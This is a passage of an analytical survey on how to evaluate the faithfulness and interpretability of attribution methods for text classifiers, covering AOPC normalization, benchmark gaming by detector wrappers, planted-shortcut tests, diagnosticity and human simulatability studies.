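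| Dataset | Ranking classifiers: comprehensiveness | Ranking classifiers: sufficiency | Ranking methods: comprehensiveness | Ranking methods: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalization usually changes the ranking of classifiers more than the ranking of methods, which supports using plain AOPC to compare methods on one classifier. The pattern is less uniform than Edin and colleagues suggest, since on SNLI the sufficiency ranking of classifiers stayed the same after normalization while the ranking of methods changed somewhat. SNLI and AG-News also had only three classifiers each, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.33.

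Normalization hardly changed the order of the classifiers for comprehensiveness on the three sentiment datasets. The earlier studies by Chen and Ji and by Yoo and Qi reported an AOPC that is a form of comprehensiveness, and they used it largely on sentiment. Their rankings could therefore well survive normalization, although the size of the gaps would change. Normalization had a larger effect on short texts. Edin and colleagues suspect that most tokens in long texts make no difference, so the limits of all classifiers move towards 0 and 1.

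Normalization cannot change which of two methods scores higher on a single text, because it subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same number. The rankings of methods changed only because the researchers averaged scores over many texts. Dividing by $A_{\max}-A_{\min}$ gives more weight to texts on which the removal order makes little difference. If the limits for a text are 0.01 and 0.02, a difference of 0.005 in AOPC becomes 0.5 after normalization. If the classifier gives the same output whichever tokens are removed, the formula divides zero by zero. RoBERTa may come close to this on many harmless comments.

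### What normalization leaves in place

Normalization removes some differences between classifiers that are unrelated to the attribution. The probabilities for the full text and the fully masked text appear in $A$, $A_{\min}$ and $A_{\max}$, so they cancel, and a classifier's prediction for an empty text no longer raises or lowers its score. Halving all the falls in output wouldn't change the normalized score either.

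The normalized score can still depend on how sharply a classifier turns its raw outputs into probabilities. Doubling the raw outputs of a two-class model leaves every predicted class unchanged, but it raises a probability of 80 per cent to 94 and one of 99 per cent to 99.99. This stretches some steps of the removal curve more than others, which can change the normalized score.

The limits themselves are computed from damaged text. To find $A_{\max}$, the search tries thousands of partly masked versions and keeps the ones that lower the probability most. If a mask token in a certain position disrupts the classifier, the search will probably include that position and count the result as the best possible explanation. A faithful attribution would then score well below 1 because it doesn't reflect that disruption. The generative model GPT-2 has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues replaced removed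 tokens with its end-of-text token. Its comprehensiveness and sufficiency were similar, as if it hardly mattered whether the important or the unimportant tokens were removed first. They suspect that an end-of-text token in the middle of a sentence disrupts the model whichever word it replaces. Limits computed from the same inputs cannot correct for this.

It is also unclear why a score of 1 on one classifier should count as equal to a 1 on another. Shanklin and colleagues analyse faithfulness criteria as ways of ranking explanations of one fixed model. They treat two formulas as equivalent if one is a rescaled and shifted version of the other, where the scale and shift may depend on the model and the text but not on the explanation. For any single text, AOPC and normalized AOPC are equivalent, so their shared idea of faithfulness doesn't determine how to compare scores between models. Setting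 every classifier's best order to 1 is a reasonable convention, but it needs a separate argument.

Even with the convention, the score depends on how well a method suits a classifier. The toy models $f_3$ and $f_4$ have the same Shapley values, 0.35 for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and 0.15 for $x_3$ and $x_4$. Removing the inputs in that order gives $f_3$ its highest possible AOPC, and so a normalized score of 1. For $f_4$, the total fall in output after each removal is 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.0. This gives an AOPC of 0.85 and a normalized score of about 0.73, because removing $x_2$ has no effect once $x_1$ is gone. The scores differ even though the Shapley values are correct for both models and both models are simple enough to write on one line.

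Something similar may explain the remaining gap between BERT and RoBERTa. When models trained on IMDB were tested on Yelp reviews, the best attribution method reached a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.75 for BERT and 0.44 for RoBERTa. All the other methods also did substantially better on BERT. Yoo and Qi might see this as support for their suggestion. Edin and colleagues hypothesize that RoBERTa processes text in a way that fits badly with the assumptions behind current methods, such as the independence of tokens. They say that testing this would require looking inside the model.

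A better explanation method could close the gap between BERT and RoBERTa without any change to RoBERTa. The beam search produces an order for removing tokens from each text, and if the search has found the true limit, that order scores 1 by definition. Using these orders as explanations would then give both models a score of 1.

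## Whether a removal score measures faithfulness

If beam search can find the removal order with the highest score, researchers could present that order as the explanation instead of using LIME or SHAP. This would be the obvious choice if removal scores measured faithfulness. Few researchers do it, which suggests that they don't fully trust the scores.

### Scores that favour similar methods

A removal score is close to an attribution method. If an evaluator deletes only one token, the fall in probability that AOPC records equals that token's occlusion attribution. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that removal scores use one attribution method as the correct answer when evaluating another, and so measure how similar the two are.

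They tested this with a BERT classifier trained on SST-2 and three attribution methods. One was occlusion by deletion, and another was Kim and colleagues' input marginalization, which averages over substitutes that BERT proposes. The last was HEDGE, which divides a sentence into smaller and smaller spans and scores a span by replacing all the other words with padding. Ju and colleagues then changed 20 per cent of the words in each sentence and measured the area under the probability curve:

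| Change to the text | Occlusion | Marginalization | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete important words (lower is better) | **0.526** | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| Replace important words with BERT's substitutes (lower is better) | 0.666 | **0.617** | 0.702 |
| Replace unimportant words with padding (higher is better) | 0.896 | 0.874 | **0.984** |

Occlusion and marginalization each scored higher on the test that replaces tokens the way that method does. Crothers and colleagues reject removal scores for comparing classifiers but accept them for comparing explanations of one classifier. Yet the ranking of these two methods depended on the choice of replacement even though the classifier stayed the same.

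HEDGE ranked last in every test that changed the important words, even with a new placeholder. It ranked first only when Ju and colleagues changed the unimportant words instead, which is closer to measuring sufficiency.

Ju and colleagues advise against using removal scores to compare attribution methods at all, which may go too far. The evaluator runs the classifier on texts with tokens removed, so a high score shows that a ranking predicts how the classifier reacts to that kind of removal. An attribution method that resembles the metric is also not guaranteed to score higher once several words are missing. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, computed comprehensiveness by deleting words. Occlusion also works by deleting words, but it scored slightly lower than integrated gradients.

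### Searching for the highest-scoring explanation

Zhou and Shah call a score *solvable* because one can define an explanation as whatever maximises it, and then search for that explanation. An explanation $e^*$ solves the score $m$ on the text $x$ if

$$m(x, e^*) \ge m(x, e) \quad \text{for every explanation } e$$

Occlusion achieves the best possible result on two published scores. One measures whether removing the top-ranked token changes the predicted class, and the other is the correlation between the attributions and the effects of removing each token on its own. If either score defined faithfulness, no method could be more faithful than occlusion.

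Comprehensiveness and sufficiency have no ready-made solution, but they depend only on the order of the tokens and add up step by step, so beam search can approximate one. Zhou and Shah searched for the order with the largest difference between the two scores, keeping 100 partial orders at each step. They used a RoBERTa sentiment classifier and sentences of 19 words on average. The results, in per cent or percentage points, were:

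| Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Words removed before the class changes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 74.0 | 2.0 | 25.2 |
| LIME | 68.2 | 3.3 | 28.1 |
| SHAP | 61.2 | 3.4 | 36.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 52.5 | 4.4 | 39.6 |
| Occlusion | 50.9 | 4.0 | 40.6 |
| Gradient (length) | 32.7 | 10.8 | 54.5 |
| Random | 21.8 | 21.2 | 72.3 |

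The search took 4.4 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME. Keeping only one partial order cut this to 0.4 seconds and still beat LIME on both target scores.

Zhou and Shah consider whether this is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise it. The search might have found orders that suit only these two formulas, but it also had the best result in the last column, which it hadn't optimised. It might also rely on accidents, such as a word whose removal disrupts only one particular fragment of the sentence. An order built on accidents should lose its advantage when shuffled slightly. Zhou and Shah added noise to the rankings, and the search's scores remained competitive, although they fell slightly faster than the others on two measures.

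This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure in the last column also deletes words and runs the same classifier, so it shares any flaw that deletion introduces. Shuffling doesn't remove such a flaw. If the classifier's output changes oddly whenever a sentence lacks its final word, the search will rank that word highly, and the word will keep its effect after some shuffling.

Zhou and Shah also point out that one can turn any explanation method into a score. For example, if one scored attributions by how close they are to LIME's, LIME would be perfect. Most people would reject this score as circular, but choosing a removal score and then praising the methods that maximise it is circular in the same way, so the score needs a separate justification. Zhou and Shah suggest checking whether explanations help people with practical tasks, such as finding a spurious correlation. That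 would show that an explanation is useful but not that it is faithful, since Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical system of highlighted punctuation would also help its users.

### Raising scores without changing explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised comprehensiveness by changing only how a classifier treats damaged text. They put an ordinary classifier inside a wrapper containing a second BERT model, the case detector. The detector learns to recognise whether an input is an original text, the highlighted words alone, or a text without its highlighted words. For damaged inputs, it also guesses the class that the explanation was for. The wrapper then acts on the result:

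- For an original text, it returns the ordinary classifier's output.
- For highlighted words alone, it gives their class a probability of 1.
- For a text without its highlighted words, it gives that class a probability of 0.

If the classifier gives its predicted class a probability of $c$ on the original text, comprehensiveness can't exceed $c$, and sufficiency can't fall below $c-1$. A perfect detector reaches both limits, so the difference between the two scores is 1, the highest possible value, whatever the explanation highlights.

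The detectors were imperfect, but comprehensiveness still rose sharply. The explanations below consist of the top 10 per cent of tokens, and the scores are in percentage points:

| Dataset | Explanation | Ordinary classifier | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | attention weights | 18 | 89 |
| Movie reviews | LIME | 38 | 82 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | LIME | 9 | 73 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | LIME | 31 | 77 |
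| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | random words | 10 | 75 |

On movie reviews, the classifier's F1 score stayed at 92.4. On MultiRC, random words with the wrapper scored more than twice as high as LIME without it.

Hsia and colleagues say that the wrapper typically leaves explanations of original texts unchanged. This is clearest for attention weights and gradients, which need only the original text. LIME also runs the classifier on damaged copies, so its explanation stays the same only if the detector classifies those copies as original texts.

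Hsia and colleagues are mainly concerned with benchmarks, where competition to raise a score should lead to better technology but could here lead to better detectors. A classifier might also learn something like a detector by accident, for example if adversarial training raises fidelity by teaching it to treat odd text as toxic. The objection that ordinary classifiers don't contain a detector may therefore not settle the matter. Ju and colleagues make a related point about earlier attacks on attribution methods, which fail if the user can inspect the model's structure and see the added part.

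Training on masked text doesn't necessarily prevent explanations that merely encode the answer, for instance by highlighting a full stop when the prediction is positive and a comma when it is negative. EVAL-X, another set of scores, is meant to catch such explanations. It trains a separate evaluator to predict the correct label from randomly masked texts, then gives the evaluator only the highlighted tokens.

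Hsia and colleagues evaded detection by EVAL-X with a simple rule. They took the classifier's prediction and highlighted the words in the text most typical of that class in the training data. With ten highlighted words, the evaluator was right on 83.7 per cent of movie reviews, while the classifier was right on 92.5 per cent. They counted only an accuracy drop of more than 10 per cent as detection, so the rule passed. Some of the highlighted words may well be the ones the classifier used, but the rule doesn't test for this, and a high score doesn't show whether they are.

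### Planted shortcuts

A test with a known answer would avoid the circularity. Human highlights can't serve as that answer, because classifiers don't process text as people do. Ju and colleagues trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about a document, then replaced the questions with empty strings. The model kept its answer 64 per cent of the time. A faithful explanation of many of those answers might give the question little weight, even though a human annotator would highlight it.

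Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, instead gave classifiers a reason that the researchers had chosen themselves. For each dataset, they:

1. invented tokens that don't occur in the data, such as "#0" and "#1";
2. copied some of the texts, inserted these tokens at random positions, and set each label according to the tokens, regardless of what the text said;
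3. added the copies to the training data, making it 20 per cent larger, and trained a classifier;
4. checked that the classifier had learned the rule;
5. counted how many of the planted tokens each attribution method ranked at the top.

The simplest rule uses a single token, and "#1" always means class 1. Under the "token in context" rule, "#1" means class 1 only if another special token is also present. Under the "ordered pair" rule, the class depends on whether "#0" or "#1" comes first. For the last two rules, Bastings and colleagues also inserted single special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone wouldn't determine the class.

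On test texts that all contained a shortcut, the classifiers were right more than 99.6 per cent of the time. Classifiers that had never seen the shortcuts were right 50 per cent of the time, as expected from guessing. On SST-2, the attribution methods put the following percentages of the planted tokens at the top:

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
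|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | 99 | 99 | 100 | 95 | 50 | 51 |
| LIME | 98 | 88 | 77 | 100 | 84 | 85 |
| Integrated gradients | 71 | 58 | 71 | 100 | 87 | 71 |
| Gradient times input | 29 | 58 | 31 | 100 | 76 | 92 |

The length of the gradient was almost perfect for BERT, but for the LSTM it found only about half of the tokens in a two-token shortcut. The choice of baseline also affected the results for integrated gradients. The table uses a baseline of mask tokens for BERT. With the common all-zero baseline, the result for a single token fell from 71 to 29 per cent, the same as for gradient times input.

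Gradient length, the best method here for BERT, had the worst comprehensiveness of any real method in Zhou and Shah's table. The comparison is rough because their classifier was a RoBERTa model with no planted shortcut. They also tested classifiers trained with random labels and inserted clues. Those tests show more directly when a removal score gives the right answer.

One version of the experiment added a sentence such as "This is a great movie!" only to the texts labelled positive. Beam search placed 92 per cent of the planted words at the top, more than any other method. Removing the sentence turns a text of one class into a typical text of the other, so the planted words affect comprehensiveness most. Another version also added a sentence to the negative texts, such as "A total waste of time." Removing either sentence then leaves a text typical of neither class. In this version, beam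 search placed 67 per cent of the planted words at the top, compared with 72 per cent for LIME and occlusion. A ranking with a nearly optimal removal score can therefore still miss words that the classifier needed.

Zhou and Shah note that nobody can solve these planted tests by search, because the attribution method has no access to the answer. A classifier scored against hidden labels is in the same position.

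It isn't always certain which tokens the classifier uses, though. Every text in Bastings and colleagues' test for the "token in context" rule contains the context token. A classifier that used only "#0" or "#1" would also classify every text correctly, so high accuracy on that test doesn't prove that both tokens matter. The ordinary texts with single special tokens make such a classifier less likely but don't rule it out.

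Planted shortcuts are also unusually easy to describe, because one or two strange tokens alone determine the class, while a real review may contain a dozen weak clues. The test checks only whether the planted tokens come first, whereas AOPC also takes the rest of the ranking into account. Bastings and colleagues report results from a single training run for each classifier. Their tests are good evidence about which methods can expose a simple shortcut in BERT, but weaker evidence about explanations of ordinary predictions.

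### Preferring a real explanation to a random one

Planted shortcuts test attribution methods. To test the scores, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, introduced *diagnosticity*, the probability that a score prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

$$D(F) = P\bigl(u \succ_F v \;\big|\; u \succ v\bigr)$$

The notation $u \succ v$ means that explanation $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that the score $F$ rates $u$ higher. Nobody knows which of two real attributions is more faithful, so the test compares a real attribution with a random one. Chan and colleagues prove that an approximate version of diagnosticity is off by less than $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed uncertainty about which explanation in a pair is more faithful.

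Zhao and Aletras used this test to compare their soft scores with the ordinary ones. The results for soft comprehensiveness ranged from 51.4 to 56.1 per cent depending on the attribution method, and all the scores varied more between tasks than between methods. Which attribution method came out best also depended on the score used.

Low diagnosticity can mean that either the score or the real attribution is bad. Madsen and colleagues found that integrated gradients did worse than random for an LSTM on SNLI. If that result is right, a score that measured faithfulness perfectly would often rank the random explanation higher there, and the test would count each of those correct rankings as a mistake. With a planted shortcut, one could instead compare an explanation that highlights the planted token with one that doesn't.

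High diagnosticity would also be weak evidence that a score measures faithfulness. People usually want a score to tell LIME from SHAP, which is harder than telling LIME from random numbers, as the diagnosticity test requires. F-Fidelity's ranking test is somewhat harder than the diagnosticity test because it includes explanations with intermediate amounts of noise.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends diagnosticity to explanations written in words, using models edited to change what causes an answer. Suppose a model bases its answer that Rihanna is not a researcher on her being a singer. An explanation that instead mentions her number of albums would be unfaithful even though the answer is correct, so the score should prefer one that mentions her being a singer.

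### Small changes and similar texts

Other criteria do not involve removing words. *Stability* requires similar texts with the same prediction to have similar attributions. Researchers often search for counterexamples to stability to discredit a method. Ju and colleagues describe one such attack on LIME and integrated gradients, which lowered the rank correlation between attributions by over 20 per cent while changing less than 10 per cent of the words on average.

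Ju and colleagues object that the classifier may really have reached the same answer in a different way. To show that this happens, they built a two-stage classifier. An extractor picks 20 per cent of the words in a sentence, and a second network classifies the sentence from those words alone. They then searched for synonym replacements that kept the prediction but changed the extractor's choice as much as possible. For 31.8 per cent of SST-2 sentences, replacing 10 per cent of the words was enough to produce a version with no selected words in common with the original. Replacing 20 per cent raised this to 50.5 per cent of sentences.

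A faithful explanation of such a classifier should change along with the selected words, so it would fail a stability test. One weakness in this evidence is that the extractor reads the whole sentence before choosing words, so it could compute a prediction first and encode it in its selection, much like the full stop and comma that EVAL-X was meant to detect. Two selections with no words in common could then come from much the same computation. A method can also easily be stable without being faithful. For example, a method that always gives the first word the highest attribution and the last word the lowest would be perfectly stable under synonym replacement but useless as an explanation.

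*Sensitivity* criteria measure how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input. Examples that Shanklin and colleagues analyse include PGI and PGU (prediction gap on important and unimportant features), which add random noise to numerical features. The noise should change the prediction a lot when added to important features and hardly at all when added to the others.

A sensitivity test that slightly perturbs word embeddings would avoid placeholders, but it would measure something different from removal. When a classifier is confident, small changes to the original text's embeddings barely change its probability, so slightly perturbing "beautiful" may have no effect even if deleting the word would change the predicted class. The two tests can therefore rank the same attributions differently, and both rankings can be accurate for the classifier.

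### A text on which two scores disagree

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree even when nothing goes wrong with the damaged texts. Suppose a classifier reads "Superb, wonderful, never dull" and gives these shortened versions the following probabilities of being positive:

| Text | Positive probability |
|---|---|
| superb, wonderful, never dull | 95% |
| wonderful, never dull | 93% |
| superb, wonderful, dull | 60% |
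| superb | 90% |
| never | 50% |

These reactions are all sensible. "Superb" is enough to make a review positive, but "wonderful" can replace it. "Never" is no praise on its own, but without it the review calls the film dull. Now compare an explanation that highlights only "superb" with one that highlights only "never":

| Highlighted word | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
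|---|---|---|
| superb | 95 − 93 = 2 | 95 − 90 = **5** |
| never | 95 − 60 = **35** | 95 − 50 = 45 |

Comprehensiveness strongly prefers "never", and sufficiency strongly prefers "superb". More accurate measurement wouldn't help, since the probabilities are exact by assumption.

Shanklin and colleagues construct a more general case with four features and three attributions. A different attribution scores best on each of three metrics: sufficiency, comprehensiveness and Yeh and colleagues' infidelity. Adding a feature never lowers the model's output in this case, so the disagreement doesn't require a word like "dull" that counts against the prediction.

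### Eight criteria in one formula

To find out where such disagreements come from, Shanklin and colleagues write each criterion in the same form:

$$\text{Faith}_\Sigma(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu_{x,e}}\bigl[\ell_{x,e}(\omega; s)\bigr]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation, $x$ the input, and $s$ the model's score for the predicted class. The *specification* $\Sigma$ consists of three choices. The distribution $\nu$ determines which altered inputs to compare with the original. The assessment $\ell$ determines what counts as a good result in each comparison. The aggregation $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments into one number.

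They rewrite eight criteria in this way, reversing signs where necessary so that higher is always better:

| Criterion | Comparison | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random changes to the input | minus the squared error of the predicted change | mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of features replaced | actual fall, paired with the sum of the attributions | correlation |
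| Comprehensiveness | highlighted features removed | fall in the score | mean |
| AOPC | more and more top-ranked features removed | fall in the score | mean |
| PGI | noise in top-ranked features | size of the change | mean |
| Sufficiency | only highlighted features kept | score kept, minus the original score | mean |
| Insertion | top-ranked features restored step by step | score reached | mean |
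| PGU | noise in all other features | minus the size of the change | mean |

In the table, comprehensiveness and AOPC have the same assessment and aggregation and differ only in which texts they compare. PGI, unlike AOPC, ignores the direction of a change. If removing or disturbing a word makes the classifier more confident, PGI counts this as evidence that the word matters, while AOPC counts it against the explanation.

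Conditions on the formula keep the three choices separate. For example, the comparisons may not depend on further runs of the model, and the assessment may use only the model's scores for the original and altered inputs. A rewritten criterion must also rank every pair of explanations as the original criterion does. The framework excludes ROAR, which retrains the model.

### Measurement error or different questions

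Criteria could disagree because people have different ideas of faithfulness, because they apply the same idea to different claims about the model, or because they measure the same claim with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the eight criteria mostly apply one idea to different claims. All eight check an explanation's claim against the model's outputs, but requiring the explanation to be accurate doesn't determine what it claims. Highlighting a word could mean that the prediction depends on the word or that the word is enough for the prediction. Faithfulness is therefore not fully specified until someone decides what the explanation is for.

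The alternative is to treat the scores as imperfect measurements of one quantity, like readings from several thermometers, then check how well they agree and perhaps average them. Shanklin and colleagues reply that their formula reproduces each criterion exactly, so the criteria differ in what they define, not just in how accurately they calculate it. I don't find this decisive, because one could also write exact formulas for the height of mercury in a tube and the resistance of a wire, and both can still be used to measure temperature.

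Their argument that the claim is unclear is stronger, and the example of "superb" and "never" supports it. One word is enough for the prediction and the other is needed, and averaging the two scores would hide that difference. Tests that plant a single-token shortcut don't expose the problem, because the planted token is both needed and enough. A score could pass every such test and still leave it unclear how to rank "superb" and "never".

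Some disagreements still look like measurement error. Suppose the claim is that the classifier depends on the information in "solemn". Deleting the word and replacing it with an unknown-word token are both rough ways to remove that information, so any effect of the token itself is a measurement error. If the claim is about how the classifier handles unknown words, the same effect is the correct result. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement is part of the specification or the measurement, which seems right because the answer depends on the claim.

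Shanklin and colleagues may also find agreement on what faithfulness is partly because of which criteria they selected. All eight criteria depend only on the model's outputs, as the conditions on the formula require. Someone who thinks an explanation must match the model's internal computation would reject all eight, however their details were filled in. Shanklin and colleagues mention this view as a possible rival, but their framework can't represent it.

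Their case study is about the notices that US lenders must send to rejected credit applicants, stating the principal reasons for the rejection. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a version of Shapley values that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the notice supports a reference close to the approval threshold, because the applicant needs to know where the application fell short. That purpose doesn't settle how to treat interactions between features. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, so a notice with two reasons names the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the history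 or the credit use would remove the full 4. If the credit-use entry was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

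## Ways to score a model's interpretability without removing tokens

Researchers can score a whole model's interpretability without removing tokens by measuring how few words it relies on, how simple a function it computes, how well people can predict its answers, or how well someone can describe what its internal parts respond to. They have proposed measures of all four, but mostly for generative models or models that take tables of numbers, and each has problems when applied to text classifiers.

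### How concentrated the attributions are

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, want explanations to be simple as well as faithful, because people can't take in much information at once. They measure complexity by entropy. Each attribution $a_i$ first becomes a share of the total, ignoring its sign:

$$P_i = \frac{|a_i|}{\sum_j |a_j|} \qquad \text{Complexity} = -\sum_i P_i \ln P_i$$

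The result is 0 if one token has all the weight and $\ln N$ if $N$ tokens share it equally. The two linear toy models from Edin and colleagues have the following values, given here in natural-log units instead of bits:

| Attributions | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally weighted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 1.28 | 3.6 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.80 | 2.2 |

The last column is $e$ raised to the power of the entropy. By this measure, the second model relies on about two inputs and the first on nearly four.

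These attributions are exact. For BERT, the entropy also depends on the attribution method, so errors in the method can carry over to it. A method that gave all the weight to the final full stop would have an entropy of 0, the best possible value. Swapping the 0.7 and the 0.2 in the table would make the attribution wrong without changing its entropy. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, two explanations, (−1, 0) and (0, 1), disagree about which feature matters. Both have an entropy of 0, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the highest entropy possible for two features. Redundant words are also a problem, because under the OR rule occlusion gives both tokens an attribution of 0, which makes their shares zero divided by zero.

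Entropy also depends on how long a text is and how the tokenizer divides it. The maximum is 2.3 for ten tokens and 6.2 for 500, so long reviews tend to look more complex. If a tokenizer split the second model's 0.7-weight input into two pieces of 0.35 each, that model's entropy would rise from 0.80 to 1.29, just above the first model's 1.28. BERT and RoBERTa use different tokenizers, which could account for part of any difference in entropy between them.

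Sun and colleagues compute entropy over only the top-ranked items in each explanation, and base the number of items on how many span pairs their method finds in the text. This makes tokens and spans comparable within one text, but the number of items still varies from text to text.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes *effective complexity*, the smallest number of important features one must keep for the model's expected loss to stay within a chosen tolerance. This measure checks the attribution against the model. But it requires the model's output when the other features are unknown, so for text it has the same problems as sufficiency.

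### How complicated the function is

Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, score the function that a model computes, without using attributions. They split the model's output into three parts:

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \text{IA}(x)$$

Here $f_0$ is the average prediction and $f_j$ is the *main effect* of feature $j$, a curve showing how the prediction changes on average as that feature moves through its range. $\text{IA}(x)$ is whatever remains, which must come from interactions. They then compute three numbers:

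- *Features used.* Replace one feature's value with a value from another row of the data, and repeat this for a sample of rows. If any prediction changes, the feature counts as used.
- *Interaction strength.* Add up the squares of $\text{IA}(x)$ over the data and divide by the sum of the squares of $f(x)-f_0$. The result is 0 if the main effects reproduce the model exactly.
- *Main effect complexity.* Approximate each curve with straight segments until they explain 95 per cent of its variation, and count the coefficients needed. A straight line counts as 1. The average over features gives more weight to larger effects.

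If all four combinations of two tokens being present or absent are equally common, interaction strength is 1/3 under both the OR rule and the AND rule. It therefore doesn't show whether the tokens are redundant or both necessary, whereas the sign of an interaction index does.

Molnar and colleagues applied the measures to models that predict the quality of white wines, on a scale from 0 to 10, from 11 chemical properties. An automated search for low error and low complexity found 27 models, each offering a different compromise. Four of them were:

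| Chosen for | Average error | Features used | Main effect complexity | Interaction strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest error | 0.41 | 11 | 4.2 | 0.64 |
| Straight-line main effects | 0.58 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Weak interactions | 0.52 | 11 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Few features | 0.59 | 4 | 2 | 0.2 |

The second model has the simplest effects and no interactions, but it uses all 11 properties. The fourth model uses only four properties, but they interact. To call either one more interpretable, we have to decide how bad an interaction is compared with an extra property. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) describes a proposal for combining such quantities into a score between 0 and 1, based on the number of "cognitive chunks" (separate pieces of information) in the input and output and on how much the chunks interact. The score rests on the assumption that fewer chunks make a model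 more explainable.

A complicated function can also be easy to follow. On data about superconductors, a decision tree two levels deep had an interaction strength of 0.22, close to the 0.25 of a random forest, which combines many trees. A person can work through the small tree in two steps, but few would try to follow the forest. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures ignore the structure of the model.

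*Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that attempts to quantify interpretability have focused mainly on tabular data. The number of features used is hard to define for text. Every wine has the same 11 properties, but texts differ in both their words and their length:

- If each entry in the vocabulary is a feature, BERT has 30,522 of them. It probably uses nearly all, because changing a token almost always changes the output at least slightly.
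- If each position is a feature, the fifth token is "solemn" in one review and "the" in another, so the feature has no stable meaning.
- If each text has its own count, the same classifier uses a few features on a tweet and hundreds on a long review.

Ignoring small changes in output would lower the counts, but the counts would then depend on the threshold for a small change. Replacing the fifth token of one review with the fifth token of another, as the test does, also often breaks the grammar, just as deletion does. Main effect complexity means little for a token that is either present or absent, because a straight line always fits two points.

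### Whether people can predict the output

A model is *simulatable* if a person can predict how it will behave on new inputs. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two tests. In *forward simulation*, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, they also see the output and say what would have to change to produce a different one.

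Forward simulation is trivial if the explanation reveals the answer, as LIME does when it displays a predicted probability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this by explaining some inputs and testing people on others:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with their correct labels and the model's predictions, but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
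3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The change in accuracy between the second and fourth steps is the estimated effect of the explanations, though seeing the examples again might improve accuracy by itself. In the counterfactual version, participants saw an input with the model's prediction and then predicted the model's output for an edited copy. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction, then with one. In the forward test, the model was wrong on half of the inputs, so participants couldn't do well by guessing the correct label.

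The participants were 32 undergraduates, who gave 2,166 answers in total. One model classified excerpts from film reviews with 81 per cent accuracy, and the other predicted from a table of personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Besides LIME, the study tested Anchor, which gives a rule such as "if the text contains this word, the prediction is positive", a prototype method, which shows the most similar known case, and a decision-boundary method, which shows edits that would change the class. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points with 95 per cent confidence intervals, were:

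| Explanation | Film reviews (62.7% correct before) | Income (70.7% correct before) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| All four combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

No method clearly helped with the reviews. LIME's gain on the income data is the only one whose interval excludes zero. With ten independent comparisons, at least one such result would appear about 40 per cent of the time even if no explanation had any effect. But the intervals are so wide that LIME could have raised accuracy on the reviews by ten points.

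Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. For text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Asking people whether they understand a model is therefore a doubtful substitute for testing whether they can predict its behavior.

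One test item shows how an explanation can mislead. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and participants had to predict its label for "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". LIME had given each of the five words it selected a weight below 0.04, which suggested that changing them would make no difference. The prediction became negative, and participants who had seen explanations from the various methods got only 7 of 13 answers right. Hase and Bansal concede that no real review would use such wording, but they want to assess all of a model's possible behaviour. The dispute about whether nonsense is a fair test therefore applies to counterfactual simulation too.

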